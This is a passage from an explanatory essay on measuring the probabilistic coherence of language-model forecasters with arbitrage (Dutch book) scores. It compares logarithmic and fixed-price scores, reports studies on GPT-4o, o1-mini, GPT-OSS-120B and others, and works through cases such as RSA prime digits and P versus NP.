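- *Where the relations come from.* The tester needs a way to check them and to throw out bets that rely on a false one. Gebele and Matthes describe two markets on the highest temperature in New York that look identical, but one uses readings from Central Park and the other from LaGuardia Airport. Both their system and a human checker got this pair wrong. A forecaster who gives the two markets different probabilities may simply have read the rules more carefully.
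- *How much profit to tolerate.* In one experiment, Dragonevskiy set 5 cents per share as the level below which the typical contradiction would be too small to pursue. The same threshold is more lenient towards longer contradictions. A set of tickets round a ring of *n* judges can never guarantee more than 1/*n* dollars per share, so at 5 cents no ring of 20 or more judges could ever make a forecaster fail, whatever its prices. Saguillo and colleagues looked only for opportunities worth at least 5 cents on the dollar. That would have excluded most of the basketball episodes, where the median return was about 1%.

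## Arbitrage scores of language models, their formulas and findings

Suppose one forecaster gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation, and another gives 89% and 1%. The first pair adds up to 110% and the second to 90%, so a bettor who trades one share in the claim and one in its negation at those prices is sure to gain 10 cents against either forecaster. Whether the two mistakes are equally serious depends on how many shares the bettor may trade, and the two main arbitrage scores for language models set that limit differently.

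*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) lets the prices move as the bettor trades, until no sure profit remains. Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and let the bettor trade one share in total. The 89/1 prices are more than five times as bad as the 50/60 prices on the moving-price score, but the two are equally bad on the fixed-price score.

### Prices that move as the bettor trades

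If prices never moved and nothing limited the stakes, a bettor could repeat a winning trade forever and every incoherent forecaster would lose an infinite amount. To get a finite number, Paleka and colleagues treat the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of a *logarithmic market maker*, a pricing rule that comes from the economist Robin Hanson. The price of a share rises as the bettor buys and falls as the bettor sells. A bettor who moves the price of a claim from *p* to *p*′ ends up with

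- log *p*′ − log *p* dollars if the claim is true, and
- log(1 − *p*′) − log(1 − *p*) dollars if it is false,

where the logarithms are natural ones. Moving a price from 50% to 60%, for example, earns 18 cents if the claim is true and loses 22 cents if it is false. The number of shares this takes is the change in log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), here about 0.4.

Now let the forecaster give *a* to a claim and *b* to its negation. The bettor moves the two prices to *p* and 1 − *p*. (Stopping at prices that don't add up to 100% would leave some sure profit uncollected.) If the claim is true, the two trades together earn

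2 log *p* − log(*a*(1 − *b*)),

and if it is false they earn

2 log(1 − *p*) − log((1 − *a*)*b*).

A higher *p* raises one of these amounts and lowers the other, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. That happens when

*p*/(1 − *p*) = √(*a*(1 − *b*)) / √((1 − *a*)*b*),

and putting this value of *p* back into either expression gives the guaranteed profit:

−2 log( √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*) ).

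At 50/60 the two square roots are √0.20 ≈ 0.447 and √0.30 ≈ 0.548, which add up to 0.995 and give a score of about 0.010. At 89/1 the roots are √0.8811 ≈ 0.939 and √0.0011 ≈ 0.033, which add up to 0.972 and give a score of about 0.057.

The two scores differ almost entirely because the bettor trades a different number of shares. The bettor sells the 50/60 forecaster about 0.2 shares in each claim, which brings the prices to 44.9% and 55.1%. It buys about 1.25 shares in each claim from the 89/1 forecaster, which brings the prices to 96.6% and 3.4%. Each pair of shares earns roughly 5 cents in both cases.

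One reason to prefer this is that the 89/1 forecaster has in effect put the chance that the claim is false at both 11% and 1%, and an insurer would charge eleven times as much at the first figure as at the second. Paleka and colleagues say that treating the two forecasters alike, as an earlier set of consistency tests did, is counterintuitive for many purposes.

The logarithmic score has no upper limit, so a few extreme answers can dominate an average. A forecaster that gives 1% to a claim and 1% to its negation scores 3.2, and one that gives 0% to both scores infinity. Small contradictions add very little, because the score is roughly proportional to the square of the discrepancy. Probabilities of 50% and 51% score 0.0001, a hundredth of the score for 50% and 60%. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the score reaches 0.01, a threshold based on a forecaster who gives two rival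 parties probabilities that total 110%. Much smaller discrepancies fail when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. For example, 1% and 95% total only four points less than 100% but score 0.016.

The same method works for conditional questions. Take the prices of "P", "Q if P" and "P and Q". A bet on "Q if P" is void if P doesn't happen, so it earns and costs nothing in that case. Coherence requires the first price times the second to equal the third. If *r* is that product and *c* is the price of "P and Q", the guaranteed profit is

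−2 log( √(*rc*) + √((1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)) ).

A forecaster who gives 50% to P, 60% to "Q if P" and 40% to "P and Q" has *r* = 30% and *c* = 40%, and scores 0.011. For most other relations, Paleka and colleagues found no manageable formula and used a numerical method. It shifts all the prices continuously, at rates that make the bettor's profit grow equally in every outcome, and stops when no such rates exist.

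They also report a statistical score that involves no bettor. It is based on a hypothetical forecaster who estimates each probability by running a simulation of the world a fixed number of times, and it measures how far the actual discrepancy exceeds the random error of such estimates. With a threshold that corresponds to 400 runs, it passes and fails roughly the same simple cases as the arbitrage score.

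### Fixed prices and one share

Andrews and Sarkar use the formula that Dragonevskiy's bounded traders share, but without a cap on the number of claims. The bettor chooses stakes *b*₁, *b*₂, …, positive to buy and negative to sell, with |*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + … no more than 1. The arbitrage profit is the largest value that the bettor can guarantee for

*b*₁(*w*₁ − *p*₁) + *b*₂(*w*₂ − *p*₂) + …

across all outcomes *w*. A "unit staked" here is one share that pays $1, whatever the share costs. For a claim and its negation, the best trade is half a share in each, and the profit is half the distance of the total from 100%. That gives 0.05 for both 50/60 and 89/1.

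As with Dragonevskiy's traders, the arbitrage profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change in any single price. Andrews and Sarkar spell out the minimax step in the proof. An opponent who wants to minimize the profit can commit to a probability distribution over outcomes before the bettor chooses stakes, without changing the result. The bettor's best reply is to stake the whole unit on the claim whose price is furthest from its probability under that distribution, and the gain is exactly that difference. So the opponent does best by choosing the coherent forecast whose largest difference from the stated prices is smallest.

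In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the adjacent range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. Treated as prices, the first two add up to only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a share in each separate range and sells a third of a share in the combined one. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps a third of the 0.0334 difference, or 0.0111. Raising both separate prices by 0.0111 and lowering the combined price by the same amount would make the prices consistent.

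Andrews and Sarkar present this case as particularly incoherent. Its logarithmic score is about 0.0009, less than a tenth of Paleka and colleagues' threshold for a failure. A failure rate under one score therefore can't be compared with a profit under the other.

For questions without conditions, the logarithmic score is also a distance to the nearest coherent forecast, by the same exchange of minimum and maximum. It just uses a different ruler. Changing a price *p* to *m* counts as

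*m* log(*m*/*p*) + (1 − *m*) log((1 − *m*)/(1 − *p*)),

and the total over all the claims has to be as small as possible. On this ruler a move from 1% to 6% is longer than a move from 50% to 55%. Repairing the 89/1 prices therefore gives 96.6% and 3.4%, while the evenest repair on the fixed-price ruler gives 94% and 6%.

### What the imagined bettors know

Neither bettor knows anything about politics or the stock market. Paleka and colleagues' bettor sees the prices of two to four related questions and knows which combinations of answers are possible. For each group of questions, it evaluates one formula or does a short numerical calculation, and the work per group doesn't grow with the number of questions in the test. In Dragonevskiy's terms, this bettor belongs roughly to levels 2 to 4, with ten permitted rules, although Dragonevskiy's traders don't place conditional bets. Paleka and colleagues'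 bettor can't combine prices from different groups, so it would miss a contradiction that spans several groups.

Andrews and Sarkar's bettor may use the prices of all 14 events for a stock in one bet, which puts it in the top level. With so few events, it does as well as an unlimited bettor.

Unlike the traders of the logical induction criterion, neither bettor can remember past prices or bet on a pattern. A zero score therefore rules out only a tiny part of the strategies an efficient trader might use.

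In most of these tests, the bettor has an advantage over the model. The bettor sees all the model's answers, while the model answers each question in a separate session without seeing the others.

### Ten checks on the models of 2024

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, all now superseded, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions had been settled by late August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

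GPT-4o then combined these questions into groups, such as a claim and its negation, or two claims plus the questions of whether both are true and whether either is. To avoid absurd combinations, a language model rated up to 2,000 candidates for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-rated for each check. A separate language model call removed groups whose questions were not related as intended. Most forecasters answered 5,000 groups, one question at a time.

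The table shows the share of groups that o1-mini failed on the logarithmic score. It also shows the correlation, across forecasters, between the average score on each check and the *Brier score*, which is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower is better on both scores, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters were also more accurate. Each cell lists the figure for the forecasting sites first, then the figure for the news questions.

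| Questions in the group | What coherence requires | o1-mini failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, "not P" | The prices add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| P in two wordings | The prices are equal | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| P and Q, where P implies Q | P costs no more than Q | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| P, Q, "both", "either" | P plus Q equals "both" plus "either" | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
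| P, Q, "both" | "Both" costs no more than P or Q, and at least P plus Q minus 100% | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| P, Q, "either" | "Either" costs at least as much as P or Q, and no more than their sum | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| P, "Q but not P", "either" | The first two add up to "either" | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
| P, "Q if P", "both" | P times "Q if P" equals "both" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| P, "Q if P", "R if P and Q", "all three" | The first three multiply to "all three" | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
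| P, Q, "P if Q", "P if not Q" | P is the average of the conditional prices, weighted by Q | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

The model o1-mini failed more than half the time even when the two questions meant the same thing. It did about as badly with two wordings of a claim as with a claim and its negation, so negation was probably not the main problem. Some of these failures may be random, because a model can give different answers to the same question, and the test did not separate this variation from the effect of the wording.

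The logarithmic score, averaged over all ten checks, correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on news questions. For the statistical score, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, because including them would have made the correlations look stronger.

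This supports using consistency as a stand-in for accuracy less strongly than the highest figures suggest. The news result comes from 12 forecasters, several of which are the same model with and without an instruction to reason first. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.49 among 12 independent cases is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.8. Better models may also be better at both forecasting and staying consistent. Paleka and colleagues checked this by correlating the Brier score with the models' error rates on a general exam of college-level knowledge, and got 0.55 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions. The average logarithmic score was only slightly more informative than the exam.

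The conditional checks did better, and those that multiply probabilities had correlations of 0.71 to 0.92 with accuracy, possibly because a forecaster can't pass them by answering cautiously. A forecaster that says 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks and fails only the two multiplication checks and the one with "Q but not P". On the news questions, those three have the highest correlations with accuracy. With so few forecasters, this pattern could be a coincidence, and the "Q but not P" check was not among the best on the questions from the forecasting sites.

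### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar avoided the risk of badly matched questions by building all their events from ranges of stock returns. They drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day. They gave the model a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, without the company's name. The model then gave a probability for each of the 14 events about the next day's return, each in a separate session. They asked for four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

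They ran most of their experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. They chose it partly because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021, or about a fifth of a cent per share. The profit reached 0.1 cents on 48 of the 100 stock-days, half a cent on 15, and one cent on 6.

The other fourteen models did worse. Mistral Small 3.2 had an average profit of 0.199, which means that on a typical stock-day at least one of its 14 probabilities would have to change by about 20 percentage points for the set to be coherent. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between Mistral Small 3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, although all three are newer than GPT-OSS-120B. Each model ran with its provider's default reasoning settings, so the comparison partly reflects those settings.

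Profits varied by a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ran only from 0.197 to 0.216. The test could identify the more coherent model in 101 of the 105 possible pairs, but the more accurate model in only 32. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Some of that agreement follows from arithmetic. Replacing incoherent prices with the nearest coherent ones, measured by squared distance, lowers the average squared error in every possible outcome. An arbitrage profit of 0.2 on 14 events implies an avoidable Brier penalty of at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003, and more if several prices are wrong. This is not negligible, since the Brier scores of all 15 models lie within 0.019 of each other. General ability probably explains part of the rest, as it may for the 2024 models. The accuracy figures are also harder to interpret because several models' training data may include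 the returns they were predicting.

Questions with more logical connections produced more incoherence. A longer list can raise the measured profit without any change in how well the model reasons, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared lists of equal length. Each had eight events, four about one stock alone and four about two stocks jointly. In the "linked" lists, the joint events added up exactly to one of the single-stock events, and in the "dispersed" lists they didn't. Profits were higher on the linked lists by 0.001 on average, or by 0.002 when the joint events covered two days instead of two stocks. These differences are small, but so was the baseline profit, at 0.002.

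Computing the score does not require knowing the outcome. When the researchers asked about returns on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, three to four times the next-day figure.

### How much depends on the way of asking

The *elicitation context* is everything that surrounds a request for a probability, including its wording, format, language and accompanying text. Andrews and Sarkar varied this context for GPT-OSS-120B while keeping the same 14 events. When they listed all 14 events in one prompt, the arbitrage profit fell almost to zero, about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its complement also lowered the profit. Pairing events that had little logical connection raised it, so asking more than one question at a time does not by itself explain the improvement.

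Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Most of its incoherence was therefore stable rather than random.

Giving the model more information did not reliably lower the profit either. Telling it how often the past 60 returns had fallen in each range did lower the profit. Those frequencies are coherent by construction, so a model that copied them would make no coherence errors. But instructing the model to count the frequencies itself and then adjust them by judgment raised the profit considerably, as did adding a news headline about the company.

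The researchers also inserted remarks irrelevant to the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven remarks raised incoherence, some by a factor of about ten. The largest increases came from an expression of optimism about the stock and a remark that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

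All 14 questions included the same remark, so the contradictions did not arise from telling the model different things. The gut-feeling remark plausibly caused them by pulling every answer towards 70%, including those for opposite events. Suppose the right probabilities are 30% for an event and 70% for its complement, and the remark moves each answer a tenth of the way to 70%. The prices become 34% and 70%, and a bettor can guarantee a profit of 2 cents per share, about ten times the baseline.

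Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared separate and joint questions in 30 scenarios about politics, markets and technology. The scenarios came from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. Ten paired a claim with its negation, ten used six thresholds for one quantity, and ten put the same question in two wordings. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, as well as Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode.

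When the models answered in separate chats, more than half the scenarios contained a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and scenario type. The rate fell sharply for all three models when they answered within one conversation and could see their earlier answers. It fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma's answers were inconsistent in only one of the 30 scenarios. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that carries over from one conversation to the next.

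They recorded only whether a Dutch book existed, not its size, reasoning that a bettor could multiply any sure gain by raising the stakes. Their rates are therefore hard to compare with those of Paleka and colleagues. The next table gives both arbitrage scores for four contradictions that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced in separate chats.

| Questions | Gemini's probabilities | Profit per share | Logarithmic score |
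|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 50%, 55% | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Will there be at least 1,000 deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027? Will the death toll reach four figures? | 3%, 10% | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026? At least 75%? | 60%, 80% | 0.100 | 0.049 |
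| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? Will it not? | 35%, 88% | 0.115 | 0.079 |

All four count equally in the violation rate, but the election prices would have passed the 0.01 threshold. The India–Pakistan prices are a smaller violation than 50/60 when measured by profit per share, but twice as large when measured by the logarithmic score.

A count with no tolerance is also sensitive to noise. The models answered with some randomness, so a model that said 60% in one chat and 61% in another would have failed. Some pairs of wordings also differed in meaning, so a model could reasonably give them different answers. One pair used "block" in one wording and "strike down" in the other to ask about court rulings on mail-in ballot restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Another pair equated a crash in "the US stock market" with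 a fall in the S&P 500 index.

Contradictions are also common when different models answer different parts of a problem. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) took groups of logically related questions from Paleka and colleagues and from Polymarket, and assigned the parts of each group to different models from a panel of four newer ones. Kotawala first adjusted each model's own forecasts to be coherent, but the assembled forecasts were still incoherent in 33% to 94% of the groups, depending on the logical relation.

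In one case, four specialist models each estimated the chance that the largest US stock-market launch by an AI startup in 2026 would come from a particular sector. Each model saw only its own sector, and their estimates added up to 250%. If a share in a sector pays $1 when that sector wins, a bettor who sold a quarter of a share in each would collect 62.5 cents and pay out 25. Averaging complete sets of coherent forecasts avoids this problem because the average is also coherent, but every model has to answer every question.

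### The same claim in two formats

Dragonevskiy tested four small open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. The claims were about capitals, the heights of mountains, the lengths of rivers and invented objects, so the test covered beliefs about facts, not forecasts. The prices came from the probability the model assigned to each possible first word of its answer, not from a percentage it wrote out. Each claim appeared as a yes/no question in Russian, a true/false question in English and a numbered choice in Russian.

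The 5-cent threshold was a stopping rule: Dragonevskiy would drop the planned research if every model's median arbitrage profit was below it. All four medians were below it, at 0.024, 0.000 and 0.0001 for the three Qwen models in order of size, and 0.019 for SmolLM3. Dragonevskiy accepts that result for the measure as defined, and presents the rest of the analysis as exploration after the fact.

That exploration compared the Russian yes/no format with the English true/false format. A bettor who bought a claim in the cheaper format and sold it in the more expensive one could guarantee an average profit of 0.15 per share against the smallest Qwen model, which corresponds to a price gap of about 30 percentage points. The average profit was 0.02 against the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.06 against the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.07 against SmolLM3, so the largest model was not the most consistent.

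Dragonevskiy chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it is better evidence that formats can matter than of how much they generally do. Reading prices from the first word is also error-prone. Dragonevskiy discarded one run because an answer label began with the same letters as the Russian word for "true", which reversed some of the answers. Dragonevskiy also left the numbered-choice format out of the comparison because it agreed so poorly with the other two.

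The low medians also need careful interpretation, because a model that is certain of its answers can pass many consistency checks easily. Answers of 0% and 100% leave no intermediate probabilities to reconcile. A later check by Dragonevskiy found that the 7-billion-parameter model was nearly certain of almost every answer, right or wrong. When such a model does contradict itself, the contradiction is close to the largest possible. A bettor's median guaranteed profit against it was zero on claims about capitals but 0.48 on claims about which of two rivers is longer. The most a bettor can guarantee from two prices is 0.50, so for a typical pair of river questions the model was almost certain of one answer and, when the question was asked in another form, almost certain of the opposite.

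## Which inconsistent forecasts the standard condemns and which it excuses

An arbitrage score measures how much a bettor could gain from a contradiction. It doesn't measure whether the forecaster could have avoided the contradiction, although the whole case for limiting traders rests on that. Four questions help to decide it:

1. *Recognition.* Can someone recognise the logical relation from the questions themselves, with modest computing?
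2. *Bets.* Can a bettor find the winning stakes just as cheaply?
3. *Recurrence.* Would the loss recur over similar questions?
4. *Means.* Did the forecaster have the information, time and memory to avoid the loss?

A forecast fails this test only if all four answers are yes. The test is a reconstruction from the logical induction criterion, not a published rule. The questions about recognition and bets replace the criterion's requirement that an efficient program produce the trades, and the question about recurrence replaces its requirement of unlimited gains. The question about means comes from the argument for limiting traders, not from the criterion.

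A tester has to set a number for "modest", and a natural choice is the amount of computing the forecaster spent on the questions. The tester also has to define "similar questions", for example by writing down a rule for generating them before seeing any forecasts. Otherwise the tester could make any single error look like part of a pattern by choosing afterwards which questions count as similar.

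Recognizing an inconsistency and finding bets that exploit it are separate questions because either can be hard. In a long list of claims about how judges vote, the logic is obvious, but a trader has to search for the ring of claims to bet on. When one claim implies another but the proof is very long, the bet is obvious (sell one claim and buy the other), but it is hard to know that the bet is safe.

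### Plain contradictions and random noise

Suppose a forecaster says in one session that there is a 60% chance the central bank will cut interest rates in March and a 60% chance it will not. A bettor sells the forecaster half a share in each claim and keeps 10 cents.

Recognising a negation takes very little computing. Dragonevskiy trained a small neural network to bet against a language model's prices. The network chose among eight pairs of claims at a time. Four were genuine, such as a claim and its negation, and four were decoys, such as a claim and the negation of an unrelated claim. The network saw only the prices and surface features such as negation words and shared vocabulary, and it learned from its profits alone. Training raised the share of its stakes placed on genuine pairs from about 50% to 75%.

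The forecast fails the test because the loss would recur and the forecaster could have avoided it. The same bet works on any other claim and its negation, and the forecaster could still see its first answer and only had to subtract it from 1. A forecaster can make any single mistake and still satisfy the logical induction criterion, so the fault is the habit of making such mistakes. A tester should therefore try several pairs before concluding that a forecaster has this habit.

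Small differences between repeated answers are harder to judge. Paleka and colleagues describe an election model that gives a candidate 48% with one random seed and 50% with another, and say this is no reason to dismiss the model. A bettor who sees both answers can buy half a share at 48 cents, sell half a share at 50 cents and make one cent. The logarithmic score is 0.0004, far below the failure threshold of 0.01.

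The criterion condemns any gap that never closes, however small. A trader could exploit a price that moved between 48 and 50 cents forever, just as it could exploit the swings between 40 and 60 cents. Small gaps are excused only if the tester adds a tolerance. The main reason to add one is that reducing small gaps takes a lot of computing. Averaging 25 independent answers cuts the random error to a fifth, which saves only a cent here, but takes 25 times as much computing.

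The tolerance should depend on how often the tester asks, because a tester who asks enough times can make any noisy forecaster exceed a fixed limit. If answers to one question follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, two of them differ by about 2.3 points on average, which is worth 1.1 cents per share to a bettor. The highest and lowest of ten answers differ by about 6.2 points on average, which is worth 3.1 cents.

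If one wording of a question usually gets a higher answer than another, the gap isn't noise, and a bettor can decide which wording to sell before seeing either price. A tester can check for such a gap by asking each wording several times and comparing the averages. Noise would explain little of any inconsistency in GPT-OSS-120B's answers, because the model repeated its answer exactly on 95% of the questions that Andrews and Sarkar asked it.

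### The last digit of an unknown prime

RSA encryption relies on large numbers that are the product of two primes. The product can be public, but finding the primes from it is very hard. We could ask a forecaster for the last digit of the smaller prime factor of a 1024-bit RSA number that nobody has factored. A large prime can't end in 5 or an even digit, so the answer must be 1, 3, 7 or 9.

A forecaster that gives 25% to each possible last digit of the smaller prime (1, 3, 7 or 9) passes the test. A logically omniscient reasoner would put 100% on the right digit, but no known efficient method finds it. The last digit of the product doesn't rule out any of the four. If the product ends in 1, for example, the smaller and larger primes may end in 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9.

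A forecaster that gives 40% to each of the four possible last digits fails the standard. A bettor can sell a quarter of a share in each digit, collect 40 cents, pay out 25 and keep 15. The bettor doesn't need to factor the number, only to know that primes larger than 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the same trade works on the next number.

The standard also condemns forecasts that break the rules of multiplication, even when the forecaster doesn't know the primes. If the product of the two primes ends in 1, the smaller prime ends in 3 exactly when the larger one ends in 7. A forecaster who gives 25% to the first claim and 40% to the second lets a bettor gain 7.5 cents per share without knowing either digit.

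The excuse for 25% depends on where the numbers come from. Suppose a program uses an efficient formula to generate two primes every day and multiplies them. An efficient trader could contain the same formula, regenerate the primes and win every day, so the criterion would eventually count 25% as an error. The excuse holds only if someone drew the primes at random and kept them secret. That person could also win every bet, but only by using information the forecaster never had.

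Until September 2026, the standard excused a forecaster who gave 25% to each possible last digit (1, 3, 7 or 9) of the smaller prime factor of an 896-bit challenge number. That month, *RSA-896* (Weis 2026) published the number's two prime factors, which Weis had found with the AI model Claude. Each has 135 digits and ends in 9. Finding them was hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. In the criterion's terms, this is a proof that rules out every world in which the smaller prime ends in 1, 3 or 7. If a forecaster still gives 25% to each digit, a bettor can pay 25 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the prime ends in 9, and make a sure 75 cents.

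A forecaster that can search the web therefore fails the standard if it still says 25% about RSA-896, but a model that can't search and whose training data ended before September is still excused. The verdict is the same as before for forecasts about numbers that remain unfactored. On 1 December 2026 the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* still listed 896 bits as the public record.

But the excuse for 1024-bit numbers is getting weaker. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor such keys. As the cost falls, more forecasters will be able to afford to find the factors, though few would have reason to pay for them just to improve one forecast.

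### An implication with a textbook proof

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% probability to P = NP, the claim that every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, and 2% to the collapse of the polynomial hierarchy.

The *polynomial hierarchy* is a series of classes of problems, each containing the one before, built on top of NP. In an NP problem, the question is whether some short string passes a quick check. At the next level, the question may be whether there is some short string x such that, for every short string y, the pair passes a quick check. Higher levels add more strings and keep alternating "some" and "every". The hierarchy *collapses* if all the classes are the same from some level upwards.

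If P = NP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses completely. The innermost part of any problem in the hierarchy is to decide whether some string, or every string, passes a quick check. If P = NP, a quick method can decide this. (Every string passes exactly when no string fails, so the same method covers both cases.) Replacing the innermost part with the quick method removes one alternation, and repeating this removes them all.

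P = NP would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, so the collapse must be at least as probable as P = NP. If a share in P = NP sells for 3 cents more than a share in the collapse, a bettor can sell half a share in P = NP, buy half a share in the collapse and be 1.5 cents ahead. If P = NP is true, the payouts cancel. If the hierarchy collapses for some other reason, the bettor gets another 50 cents. Prices of 2% for P = NP and 5% for the collapse would be consistent, because the hierarchy could collapse at a higher level without P = NP.

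A gap of three points could be noise, so the tester should repeat both questions. If the gap persists, the forecast fails the test. Any forecaster that can explain what the hierarchy is can probably also give the proof. A tester can find similar implications in the same textbooks. The test works even though nobody may ever settle either claim, because the criterion values the bettor's shares in every plausible world.

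The forecaster could have avoided this contradiction even if it was asked only about the hierarchy. A sensible way to estimate the chance of a collapse is to list the known ways it could happen, and P = NP is an obvious one. The probability the forecaster assigns to a collapse must be at least as high as the probability it assigns to anything on that list.

The logarithmic score of this contradiction is only 0.007, so it would be allowed under Paleka and colleagues' threshold, even though it was easy to avoid. The size of a contradiction doesn't show how easy it was to avoid.

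### An implication with a long proof, once and many times

Suppose a mathematician has proved in 300 unpublished pages that conjecture A implies conjecture B. A forecaster gives 30% to A and 20% to B. The mathematician can sell half a share in A, buy half a share in B and be sure of making at least 5 cents. Because nobody else can tell that the bet is safe, the forecast passes the test. It would keep passing until the proof came out and the forecaster had a chance to learn of it.

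The verdict changes if implications of the same kind keep coming. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two programs, *helper* and *prg*. Whenever *helper* reports an error on an input, *prg* outputs 0 on it. Suppose both programs are so slow that checking a single case takes years, and the general rule has no proof. Each day the forecaster gives 30% to "*helper* reports an error" on a new input and 20% to "*prg* outputs 0" on the same input.

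A trader can exploit this in much the same way that it exploits low prices on the slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. It sells one share in the first claim, buys one in the second, and waits for the check before betting again. The trader risks at most 90 cents on each bet and gains at least 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the size of this mistake in a logical inductor, measured on the day each new pair comes up, shrinks to zero over time, however long the individual checks take. The result extends *provability induction*, in which a logical inductor learns to trust an efficiently generated list of theorems before they are proved. They compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start believing the next ones.

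In a finite test, the verdict depends on how many results the forecaster has seen. If *helper* reports an error on 30% of inputs, 50 checked cases will include about 15 errors, and *prg* will have output 0 in all of them. If *prg* output something else in a fifth of such cases, the probability of seeing 15 zeros in a row would be only 3.5%. Even then, "*prg* outputs 0" should cost at least 24 cents, so a forecaster that has seen these results and still says 20% fails the test. A forecaster that is never shown the results is excused because it has nothing to learn from.

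### Two names for one company

A forecaster gives a 5% chance that Norvik Freight will go bankrupt this year and a 15% chance that Halden Logistics will. Suppose these are the old and new names of the same company. A bettor who knows this buys half a share at 5 cents per share, sells half a share at 15 cents per share and keeps 5 cents.

Suppose a forecaster gives inconsistent answers to two questions about whether a company will fail, because the questions use the company's old and new names and the forecaster has no record of the change. The forecaster could think for years without discovering the connection, just as thinking would not reveal the result of an unseen coin toss. A distant digit of pi is different because it can be computed. Without a record of the change, there are plausible worlds in which one company fails and the other survives. A bettor's trade against the inconsistency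 loses money in some of those worlds, so the standard excuses the forecast.

The excuse fails if the forecaster knew that the two names belong to the same company. A tester can check this by asking, in a separate question, whether they do. If the forecaster answers with a probability *s*, its prices for the two bankruptcy claims may differ by at most 1 − *s*, because the claims can have different outcomes only if the companies are different. At *s* = 80%, the gap of 10 points is allowed. At *s* = 95%, it is 5 points too wide, and a bettor who trades a third of a share in each of the two bankruptcy claims and the same-company claim can guarantee a profit of about 1.7 cents.

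Access to a search engine weakens the excuse, because one search might reveal the change of name. Whether the forecaster should have searched depends on the task. A forecaster would normally look a company up when asked for a careful estimate of its chance of bankruptcy, but not when asked for 10,000 quick estimates.

### One question in two formats

Language models often answer the same question differently across sessions or formats, and their training may be part of the cause. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Training lowers the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that minimizes this average matches the true frequency of every token in every context. Dragonevskiy proves that such a model can contradict itself from one context to another.

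Suppose two authors wrote equal amounts of the training text. One always asserts a claim *φ* and the other always denies it, so each is consistent. They also tend to write in different styles. The first author writes formally with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2 and informally otherwise, while the second writes informally with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2 and formally otherwise. The number *ρ* measures how much the style reveals about the author, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a formal text comes from the first author is

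½ × (1 + *ρ*)/2 ÷ [½ × (1 + *ρ*)/2 + ½ × (1 − *ρ*)/2] = (1 + *ρ*)/2.

The best model therefore gives *φ* a probability of (1 + *ρ*)/2 in a formal context and (1 − *ρ*)/2 in an informal one. A bettor sells a share at the higher price and buys one at the lower. The payouts cancel whether or not *φ* is true, and the bettor keeps *ρ*, or *ρ*/2 per unit staked. At *ρ* = 0.4, the model assigns 70% in the formal context and 30% in the informal one, and the bettor gains 20 cents per unit staked.

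The model is coherent within each style. In the formal style, for example, it gives 70% to *φ* and 30% to its negation, so a test that uses only one style reveals no inconsistency.

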